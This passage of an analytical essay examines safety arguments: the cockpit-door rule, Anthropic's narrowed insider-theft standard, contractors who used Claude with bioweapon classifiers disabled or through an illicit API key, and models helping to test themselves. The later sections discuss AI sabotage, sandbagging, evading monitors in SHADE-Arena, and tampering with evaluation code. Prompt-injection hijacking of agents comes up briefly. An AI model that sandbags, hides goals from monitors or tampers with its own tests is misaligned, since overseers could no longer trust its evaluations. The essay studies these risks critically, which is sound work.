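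EASA's main stated reason this time is that a lone pilot might become incapacitated. It describes the likelihood of incapacitation or a deliberate act as very low and credits medical certification and support programmes with reducing the risk at its source. But it still recommends a second person in the cockpit, so it does not treat those measures as proof that neither will happen.

### If the pilot had been on the list of attackers

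If regulators in 2002 had listed a pilot as a possible attacker, they would still have wanted a strong door. ECA says no attempt to break into a cockpit has succeeded since airlines installed strong doors, although other security measures changed at the same time. Deciding who should be able to open the door against the wishes of the person inside would have been harder.

BEA considered fingerprint readers and a key that pilots could carry when they left the cockpit. Either might have let the Germanwings captain back in, but a hijacker could seize the key or force the captain to use the reader. The pilot outside can also be the dangerous one. In 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent during a flight from New York to Las Vegas, left the cockpit and tried to get back in with his code. The first officer called on passengers to restrain him and landed safely with an off-duty captain's help.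 A fingerprint lock that nobody inside could override might have let the sick captain return to the controls.

Moving the reinforced door back to put a lavatory inside the secure area would avoid this problem in most cases, because pilots would rarely need to enter the cabin. Passengers would have one fewer lavatory, and the redesign would be expensive. A German government task force recommended looking into such layouts for new aircraft. Adding a second door to existing planes is harder, and the FAA rejected that idea in 2005 because it would complicate evacuation, smoke removal and the release of air pressure in an emergency. One airline uses a light outer panel to keep passengers away while a pilot visits the lavatory, but the BEA points out that the panel would not have prevented this crash, since the remaining pilot can still lock the cockpit door.

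The two-person rule would have been by far the easiest change to make in 2002. On Flight 9525, a flight attendant in the cockpit would have had about ten minutes to open the door. BEA also suggests that another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrow train of thought. But the co-pilot might have overpowered a flight attendant, and a second trained pilot did not save the Royal Air Maroc plane. On the EgyptAir flight, the captain returned to the controls but could not prevent the crash.

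The BEA recommended no change to the door because it considered attacks by hijackers a greater threat than another crash like this one. Its eleven recommendations covered medical follow-up, confidentiality, data on incapacitated pilots, treatment with antidepressants, protection against loss of income and support programmes. The door still had the same weakness as in 2002, but this time the investigators had named the pilot as a threat, compared the alternatives and explained why they accepted the risk.

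## Anthropic's decision to leave some insiders out of its security standard

In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, narrowed its promise to protect them from theft by insiders. It published the change and its reasons, so critics could argue about the wording rather than guess what the company assumed about its staff. Much of the argument was about a definition that might cover either fewer than a hundred people or several thousand.

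### What the standard promised

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. When people use Claude through Anthropic's products, the company's safeguards apply, including classifiers that block some requests. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without those safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this would allow the long, repeated exchanges that the company thinks people would need to get serious help with a weapon.

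Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tied the company's precautions to what its models could do. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard applied once a model passed either of two thresholds. A model passed the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. It passed the research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

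Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. The standard left out state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm these groups could already do.

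The policy also referred Anthropic's security staff to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. The report described five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the one below. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable states. Anthropic's levels are a separate scale, so meeting ASL-3 did not mean meeting RAND's level 3.

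### The change of 14 May 2025

In a footnote to the words "internal employees" in the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

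The new footnote defined a sophisticated insider as someone with lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access to them. A basic insider is someone without such access. The definitions ignore skill, so an expert hacker in the sales department would count as basic and a junior engineer with access as sophisticated. They also overlap, because an employee who could request access but has not fits both. The standard still listed employees as attackers, but no longer covered those best placed to steal the weights.

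Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its public log of changes. In the policy's own changelog, Anthropic gives a reason for each threshold. At the weapons threshold, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. The "relatively small number" of employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. At the research threshold, the danger generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within and did not depend on theft.

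Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company applied these protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### Greenblatt's objections

The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard at the last minute. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. Greenblatt suspected that the measures Anthropic had ready would have failed the old standard, because he saw little other reason to change it. He had no proof and listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. He also complained that outsiders could not tell which explanation was true.

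He also disputed Anthropic's reasons, arguing that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and that it could then spread widely. This is a serious problem for the reasoning about the weapons threshold, because one thief could copy the weights and give an unguarded model to thousands of people. Even if few people could steal the model, many could end up using it.

Greenblatt was more worried about the research threshold. A model that can replace a junior researcher could speed up AI development for a careless or hostile group that stole it. The ASL-3 standard also had to protect every later model until one reached the next threshold, which for research meant a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. He was somewhat sympathetic to the reasoning about weapons, though, and thought other AI companies had made weaker security commitments.

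He also objected that criminals often get into a company's systems by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promised protection against organised criminals. The standard therefore covered an attack by a gang that hijacked the account of an engineer with access to the weights, but not a theft by the engineer using the same account. The company's computers would receive the same commands in both cases, so to keep its promise, Anthropic had to limit what the account could do, whoever was using it.

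### Habryka's argument about cloud companies

Anthropic runs Claude partly in data centres owned by Amazon and Google. In November 2025, it announced that Microsoft would host Claude too. The same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

1. The standard covered corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those of cloud companies.
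2. The cloud companies' machines hold copies of the weights.
3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of these companies could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights.
4. So Anthropic was not highly protected against an attacker on its own list.

Habryka objected that Anthropic had published a commitment that did not match its practice. He did not consider the company's choice especially reckless, and he put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year at only about 6 per cent.

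Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud data centres as it did everywhere else, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Another participant disputed step 3, arguing that Amazon had designed its Nitro servers so that none of its employees, however senior, could read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access had often defeated such hardware. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to do to prevent such attacks, which suggested to him that they were not yet doing it.

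Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, disputed step 1. He said that the change of 14 May had excluded this threat from the policy, because people at a cloud company could be insiders too. He thought the definition of an insider used by the US government's cybersecurity agency supported this. Habryka and the people he had consulted took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners. At this level of capability, he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups.

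### A hundred people or three thousand

Habryka estimated that the excluded group contained 50 to 100 people on his reading of the policy and 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's. Karnofsky doubted the larger figure. He did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and he expected most of the excluded people to work at Anthropic.

Karnofsky was counting people authorised to access the weights, but the footnote refers to people with access to systems that process them. A data-centre manager, for example, might have access to such a system without being authorised to access the weights on it. Karnofsky acknowledged the difference and said he had asked around but was still not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

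Both readings cause difficulties for Anthropic. If access to the systems is enough to exclude someone, the standard does not cover data-centre managers, but the excluded group may be very large. If only authorised access to the weights counts, the excluded group is smaller, but the standard covers the managers as possible members of an espionage team, and Anthropic must be able to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that the managers would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, though he was not confident, and the two men did not reach agreement.

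The size of the group matters because Anthropic's reasoning about the weapons threshold relied on it being small. If each of N people independently has a probability p of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is

P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With an invented p of 1 in 10,000, the result is about 0.7 per cent for 75 people and 22 per cent for 2,500. The real difference would probably be smaller, since theft would be harder for most cloud staff than for Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic did not state in its changelog how many people it had in mind, so readers could not check whether the number was small enough.

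### Circular definition or open exclusion?

Anthropic's claim to be highly protected is not circular, because it could turn out to be false. A theft by a criminal gang, or by a salesperson with no access to the relevant systems, would count against it. Anthropic also stated which insiders it was leaving out, so the footnote is a scope exclusion, like the one in the IETF's threat model.

The exclusion could become circular if Anthropic decided who had "access" only after a theft. Anyone who steals the weights must have reached a system that holds them. If the company classed every successful insider as sophisticated for that reason, no insider theft could count against the standard. Anthropic could avoid this by listing the people with access in advance, but the dispute over cloud staff shows that the published wording did not settle who belonged on such a list.

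Neither of Anthropic's official reasons assumes that its staff are loyal. The reasoning about weapons compares how many people would get an unguarded model through jailbreaks with how many would get one through theft. That comparison could be right even if some employees were disloyal, but it overlooks the fact that a stolen model can be copied. At the research threshold, Anthropic discounted theft by human insiders partly because it was more worried about sabotage by AI systems inside the company. A separate part of the policy required Anthropic to explain in writing how it would reduce the risks from misaligned models.

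Anthropic's reason for excluding hostile states does not apply to its engineers. A state weapons programme already has experts and may gain little from a stolen model, but an engineer without training in biology could gain as much as any other amateur. At the weapons threshold, Anthropic therefore justified excluding insiders on the grounds that there are few of them.

Karnofsky came closer to the circular argument. He said that extra protection against people with authorised access brought relatively limited benefits, partly because the company had its own reasons to keep that group contained and vetted. He was treating vetting as a reason to need fewer other safeguards. He did not claim that vetted people never steal, so his argument is not circular. But how many other safeguards are worth having depends on how often vetting fails, and he offered no evidence about that.

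Greenblatt's complaint about timing is a separate issue. If Anthropic changed the standard to avoid failing it, that would be a good reason to trust its future commitments less, but it would not make the exclusion circular or show that the reasons given for it were wrong.

### Controls that restrict insiders anyway

Anthropic still restricted the insiders its standard excludes. It describes more than 100 new security controls introduced for ASL-3, several of which make theft harder for people with access.

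One measure is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A dishonest engineer would therefore have to deceive or recruit a colleague. Two employees working together could still get around the rule, and so could an outsider who coerced two employees, as the thieves at the Northern Bank did.

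Another control limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a low limit makes them slow to copy. If they were one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days. The delay gives security staff time to notice the transfer, whether the sender is a hacker or a senior engineer. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until it became very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

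Anthropic had planned for insider threats before the standard applied. Its plans, published in October 2024, included a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks, fake model weights as bait for thieves, and simulated insider attacks. The company also requires outside partners that host its models to have their own protections against insider threats.

Anthropic therefore did not conclude that it only had to defend against outsiders. But because of the exclusion, it had not promised that these controls would stop an engineer with access. It could weaken a control that worked only against such people without breaking its policy, and an auditor checking compliance with the standard would have no grounds to object.

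### The 2026 versions

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) described the new version as a voluntary framework. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

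The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July no longer distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders. The company still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it has stopped defining future safety levels by lists of required controls because it found them too rigid. Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the policy on insiders. Anthropic dropped the disputed definition without saying whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders.

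The industry recommendations are much stricter about insiders than the 2025 standard was. They apply once AI can replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost, or is probably responsible for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. A developer should then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring that stop employees and contractors from getting around the company's rules on using its models. The restrictions would apply to everyone up to the chief executive.

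For that stage, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to be moving towards this by 1 January 2027 and to achieve most of a longer list of security improvements by 1 July. In October it added physical security to that list because it is building its own data centres. The company thinks AI could automate this kind of research as soon as early 2027, so the recommendation about malicious insiders could soon apply. Anthropic describes the roadmap's targets as public goals, not hard commitments.

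The July version also promises unredacted risk reports to fewer Anthropic employees. The promise used to cover all employees with regular clearance, and now covers at least 200. Anthropic gives its growth as one reason to keep sensitive information to fewer people.

The same version proposes a new exclusion for other companies. Anthropic recommends that if AI developers accept a credible industry-wide safety regime, they should not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This could be reasonable if the regime included inspections that would reveal a theft, or if the company that stole a model would guard it just as well. But it would be circular if the only evidence that a company would not steal was that it had joined the regime.

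## The contractors who used Claude without biological-weapons filters

When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it reasoned that the danger of biological weapons came mainly from many people using an unguarded model. That same month it released its first model with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with such weapons. But the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude to help train it went without the classifiers for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

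The contractors' use of Claude without biological-weapons filters became public on 14 August 2026 in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses how the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the contractors had around 133 million exchanges with the models between May 2025 and April 2026, or about 2,660 each on average.

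### What the contractors do

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among the ways Anthropic gets training data. In the most common version of this work, a person writes a request, reads two answers from the model and marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Other workers do red-teaming, in which they play the attacker and try to get harmful answers out of a model so that the developer can train it not to give them.

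The Next Web reports that the vast majority of the 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations with Claude. Some feedback workers only rate a fixed set of answers, which would be of little use to someone who wanted to make a weapon, because they could not choose the questions.

Turning off blocking for a red-teamer can be reasonable. If a classifier interrupts every dangerous conversation, the red-teamer never finds out whether the model would have refused by itself. That would justify exempting particular people for a particular project while someone kept a record of what they did, but not exempting everyone on the platforms.

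### The setting that turned off two safeguards

These classifiers normally block dangerous requests and record them for staff to investigate. Traffic from the feedback platforms carried a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the recording. Dangerous requests were "not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to Anthropic's report as quoted by The Next Web.

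If the setting had turned off only the blocking, staff would have received alerts from the contractors' platforms and could have asked why the conversations had continued. But the setting also turned off the recording, so staff received no alerts, just as they would have received none if no contractor had ever asked about weapons. Anyone reassured by the lack of alerts would have been arguing from ignorance, like the FBI task force that found no spy because it had been unable to look for one.

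*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, recommends that engineers keep logging whenever they turn blocking off, and that they regularly send known violations through a filter to check that it raises an alarm. One such test on a contractor's account in June 2025 would probably have exposed the gap within a day. The post acknowledges that these measures take work and have blind spots. A relevant one here is that engineers will test only the platforms they remember to list.

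The setting did not affect the models' own training to refuse harmful requests. But jailbreaks can defeat that training, which is one reason Anthropic added classifiers.

### Who vetted the contractors

The vendors that supplied the contractors vetted them, and Anthropic did not. Many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to the passage The Next Web quotes. CB-1 is the less demanding of Anthropic's two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. It covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who try to make existing kinds of weapons.

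A footnote in the report adds that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The role would also have been good cover, because red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their job.

Nobody knows how many of the 50,000 contractors might have wanted a biological weapon. If the share were one in a million, an invented figure, the chance that the group included at least one such person would be about 5 per cent. At one in 100,000, it would be about 39 per cent. Both calculations treat the contractors as a random sample, but someone might apply for the job to get unfiltered access. However, few people outside Anthropic could have known that the classifiers were off, and a would-be attacker would still have needed materials, equipment and practical skill.

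Some people do seem to try to use Claude this way. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026).

### The search for misuse

The platforms had kept transcripts, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. A Claude model did the first pass. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed on the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web gives the results:

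- Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
- Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same infrastructure.
- Another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- The remaining 62 came from other work.

Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might be useful for weapons as well as for legitimate research.

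This was a serious search, and its result is real evidence that nothing terrible happened. The strength of that evidence depends first on Sonnet 5, because staff read only 92 transcripts and would not have seen a dangerous one that it missed. There is no particular reason to think a Claude model would cover up for contractors, so the concern is accuracy. Anthropic could measure that by planting dangerous conversations among the transcripts and counting how many Sonnet 5 flagged.

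The check on red-teamers was much less thorough. If 34 of their 378 transcripts had been genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Even a reader who came across one might not have recognised it, because an honest red-teamer and a real attacker can type the same words. The review was therefore weakest for red-teaming, the job that Anthropic itself had named as a way for attackers to get in.

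Setting aside the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams makes sense if the aim was to learn what contractors had done. But citing the review as evidence that nobody had misused the models would be a mistake, because it would assume that Anthropic's employees were harmless, which is premise 2 of the circular argument applied to a different group.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the missing filters increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The company thinks a person would need repeated exchanges with a model over weeks to get serious help with a biological weapon, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is.

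The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this. He thinks long use is probably more dangerous than a single conversation, but that someone stuck on only one or two steps might need just one good answer. Short conversations can also add up, and the average contractor had thousands of exchanges. Anthropic uses a similar argument to justify keeping customers' data for 30 days. According to rud.is, the company says that work on a biological weapon can look harmless one request at a time, and that it caught several attacks made through compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. Grouping the contractors' transcripts by person would be a better test for harm spread across conversations than judging each transcript separately.

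### The contractors who obtained a key

In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip about a different problem with its vendors. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work.

One of these was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which the company was not offering to the general public. According to The Next Web, the route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them, with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data, and did not break into the company's core networks.

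Ninety minutes is fast, but Anthropic had not noticed the contractors during the weeks before the tip.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably did not use the key for biological weapons. He is more worried that they might have collected Mythos Preview's answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. A model trained this way could have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

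The classifier gap showed only that a contractor could have misused a model. In the key incident, contractors the vendors had hired deliberately went beyond their authorised access. A few rule-breakers among tens of thousands of people are weak evidence of how many would help build a weapon, but they show that not everyone in the group would stay within their assigned work.

### How Anthropic corrected its February report

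Anthropic had published its first report of this kind, the *Risk Report* (2026), in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off. It rated the risk from existing types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It listed the safeguards behind that rating for Anthropic's more capable models, including classifiers, tests by outside hackers, controls against the theft of model weights, and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions".

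This last safeguard did not cover the contractors. Anthropic may have carefully vetted everyone it knew to be exempt, but tens of thousands of other people were exempt by accident. Premise 1 of the four-step argument, that every member of the group is safeguarded, was therefore false in this case.

The August report says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web. Anthropic now thinks the risk in February was low rather than very low. It also raised its current rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but for other reasons. The search found no clear misuse, but a risk rating has to cover what could have happened, and 50,000 people could use the models with one fewer safeguard than the February report assumed.

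thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" do not seem to have strict definitions, so a reader cannot tell whether the correction doubled the estimate or raised it a hundredfold.

Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks it is right to worry about this, and is troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. If someone now told him they had bypassed Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route with no classifier.

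### Is leaving out a threat the same as arguing in a circle?

Nobody is on record as saying that the contractors were safe because vendors had vetted them. The February report did not discuss the contractors, so it contained no circular argument about them. It resembles the airspace study, which accidentally left out handovers between controllers.

The effect on the final rating is the same, however. An estimate of the total risk has to add up the routes by which someone might get dangerous help:

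total risk = risk through customers + risk through stolen weights + risk through contractors + other routes

A reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether someone set the third term to zero through circular reasoning or left it out because they forgot the contractors, since both errors give the same total.

The February report left out contractors without saying that they were outside its scope. Anthropic described the report as "a risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole" and said it considered all the company's models, including those it ran only internally. A reader could reasonably have concluded that any route the report did not mention was unimportant. If the report had said that it did not cover contractors, that reader would have known to ask about them.

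The software came closer to circular reasoning than the report did. It skipped the checks on any traffic marked for internal use, a rule that treats "internal" as if it meant "safe", just as a circular definition builds its conclusion into a word. For a few employees testing a model, someone could have defended the rule with evidence about who they were and what they were doing. The same label then exempted 50,000 people whom Anthropic had not vetted, without anyone having to claim they were trustworthy. The software required no reason for the label, and that matters more than how the label came to be on their traffic.

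When Anthropic discovered the omission, it said that many vendors' vetting was inadequate, searched the transcripts and changed its rating. This was a good way to correct an oversight, but it depended on Anthropic finding the gap. If it had instead answered that vendors had vetted the contractors, its argument would have been circular.

The August report also discusses another exempt group, this time with evidence. Some AI agents with broad internet access are exempt from the classifiers. An attacker might hijack one through prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the agent will read) and make it work on a biological weapon. According to rud.is, Anthropic thinks this is extremely unlikely to give anyone serious help, mainly because people already have a strong financial motive to find a reliable way of hijacking such agents, which would give them free computing for ordinary work, yet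 nobody is known to have succeeded on a large scale. This argument is not circular, because a successful hijacking operation would count against it. But it depends on someone noticing such an operation, and Anthropic had taken eleven months to notice that its own classifiers were off.

An author who checks a list item by item can easily miss what was left off it. An outside reviewer could avoid relying on that list by starting from the company's traffic and looking for every place where the classifiers were not running. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can order an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so for the August report. The Next Web says that Anthropic published the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

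## AI models that help check their own safety

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which was its most capable model at the time, helped to test itself. Anthropic reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) that staff had used it extensively to debug the software that ran its tests, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure its capabilities, and that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand as models improve and schedules stay tight.

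### How the loop works

The tests are evidence of Opus 4.6's safety only if the test software works, and after the repairs, it works only if Opus 4.6 repaired it properly. A developer who trusted the repairs because the model had passed the tests would be arguing in a circle.

A harmful change to test software can look like an ordinary repair. The software often has to classify a failed run as either the model's behaviour or a technical fault, such as a lost connection. A small change to the rule it uses could remove bad results, and a tired engineer might approve it. Honest errors also get through. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected three of the model's published scores because an improved detector had found cheating that the first one missed. The corrections were tiny (one score fell from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent), but they show that faults in test software can survive until publication.

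Anthropic thought the risk was small for two reasons. It believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. It had also found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is circular if the evidence came from tests that the model had repaired. But Anthropic's warning was about software that measures capabilities. Anthropic looked for harmful goals mainly in a separate alignment assessment, which drew on simulated scenarios, outside testers and records of how the model behaved in real use. If Opus 4.6 did not help with that assessment, the second reason is not circular in this way. A misaligned model could still have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

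Some arithmetic shows how much then depends on the first reason. Let m be the probability, before any testing, that the model is misaligned. Let t be the probability that a misaligned model would get a clean result, whether by tampering with the tests or by behaving well during them. If a well-behaved model always gets a clean result, then

P(misaligned | clean result) = mt / (mt + 1 − m)

With invented values of 5 per cent for m and 20 per cent for t, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to about 1 per cent. If t is 100 per cent, the probability stays at 5 per cent, so the tests add nothing and only the first reason is left. To rely on a clean result, a developer therefore needs separate grounds for thinking that t is low.

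### The 2025 report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had already tried to provide such grounds for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the attempt as practice for the fuller safety arguments the company had promised for more capable models. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and they judged the risk of it very low but not fully negligible.

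In the full report, Anthropic (2025) openly excluded harm in which people play the central role, and made three claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone asks it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

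The first two claims are about ability. If Opus 4 could not carry out or conceal a complicated plot, it would matter less whether it was inclined to. Only the third is directly about the model's good conduct.

Claims about a model's abilities can still depend on its good conduct, because a capable model could perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic therefore considered whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence for each claim. It thought Opus 4 was very unlikely to sandbag on complex tasks, partly because Anthropic had trained it intensively to perform well on them. Anthropic also argued that a model that seems unreliable gets less responsibility, and so has fewer chances to do harm.

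METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the first claim but disputed the last point, since a misaligned model might prefer to hide its abilities and wait for a better opportunity.

Much of Anthropic's support for the second claim came from Opus 4's general unreliability and from experience with similar earlier models. The company also ran tests such as SHADE-Arena, which gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one that it must complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it never managed to leave out the secret task, which made it easy to catch.

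METR accepted that this evidence was informative about complicated plans, but not about simple ones. A model might recognise a test, or avoid mentioning a harmful aim, without writing down that it was doing so. Training could also have taught it to leave such thoughts out if including them had reduced its reward.

METR had asked Anthropic how much of this pressure there had been, and Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic attributes the error to internal miscommunication and says that METR's questions accelerated changes in how it trains its models. Staff found the problem because an outsider asked them to support an assumption, and nobody had to suspect Opus 4 of anything.

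METR mostly agreed with the second and third claims, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its reviewers relied partly on the model's limited abilities, evidence that becomes weaker with each new release.

### The 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 supports the same verdict, "very low but not negligible", with four claims. METR reviewed this report too. The table gives the verdicts from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on the version the reviewers first received.

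| Anthropic's claim | Does the evidence depend on the model's good conduct? | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals | Not on that of Opus 4.6, but partly on that of earlier Claude models | Mostly agree |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Yes, if the finding is to show that there are none, because the model could have hidden them | Agree |
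| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Partly, because it could have sandbagged on tests of deception | Uncertain |
| 4. Its limited hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious sabotage very difficult | Partly, for the same reason, though Anthropic trained it to do well on many of the relevant tasks | Agree |

In terms of the formula, Claim 1 is about m, Claim 2 is the clean result, and Claim 3 is that t is low. Anthropic did not think any one of these claims was enough, so it combined them and added Claim 4, that its other safeguards could contain any remaining risk.

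Claim 3 matters most in answering the charge of circularity, because it is supposed to hold even if the model is misaligned. On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning and 16 per cent when it did not reason in writing. Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. However, the model can also fail this test by bungling the secret task, so the failed attempts were not necessarily all caught.

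Opus 4.6 might also have sandbagged on SHADE-Arena. Anthropic conceded that this is harder to rule out for tests of sabotage than for mathematics or programming, where training rewards good performance, but still thought it unlikely "for the reasons discussed in Claim 1". So part of the evidence that a misaligned model could not hide its goals depends on the model probably not being misaligned.

The argument is not completely circular, because Claim 1 depends on Anthropic's training methods, its difficulty in producing subtly misaligned models even when it tried, and its experience with earlier models, rather than on the tests of Opus 4.6. Many people had used Claude Opus 4.5 for important work, and outside researchers had looked for misaligned behaviour in it, without finding signs of dangerous goals. Because Opus 4.6 was similar, Anthropic expected it to be similarly safe. Inferring each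 model's safety from that of the one before can be sound if successive models differ only slightly and someone checks the earlier models in ways that do not rely on their honesty.

Using one model to check the next has some weaknesses. To support the claim that Opus 4.6's training did not reward power-seeking, Anthropic asked the model's predecessor, Opus 4.5, to examine each environment in which Opus 4.6 had learned by trial and error and to score it from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage such behaviour. No score was above 18. The scan failed on about 4 per cent of the environments, and Anthropic told METR that people had made a basic check of those.

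METR also had private information about how Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed, and thought the differences were too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. One danger Anthropic considered was that a misaligned model helping to prepare training data could pass its aims on to later models, which would damage the chain directly. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to do this, mainly because the company had seen almost no sign that the model had a motive.

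### Testing the tests on models known to be bad

Developers can estimate t without trusting the model under test. They can train another model to misbehave, run the usual tests on it and see whether they catch it. Anthropic had done this several times:

- Human investigators identified the hidden flaw in a model that Anthropic had trained to be subtly misaligned and had tried hard to make difficult to expose.
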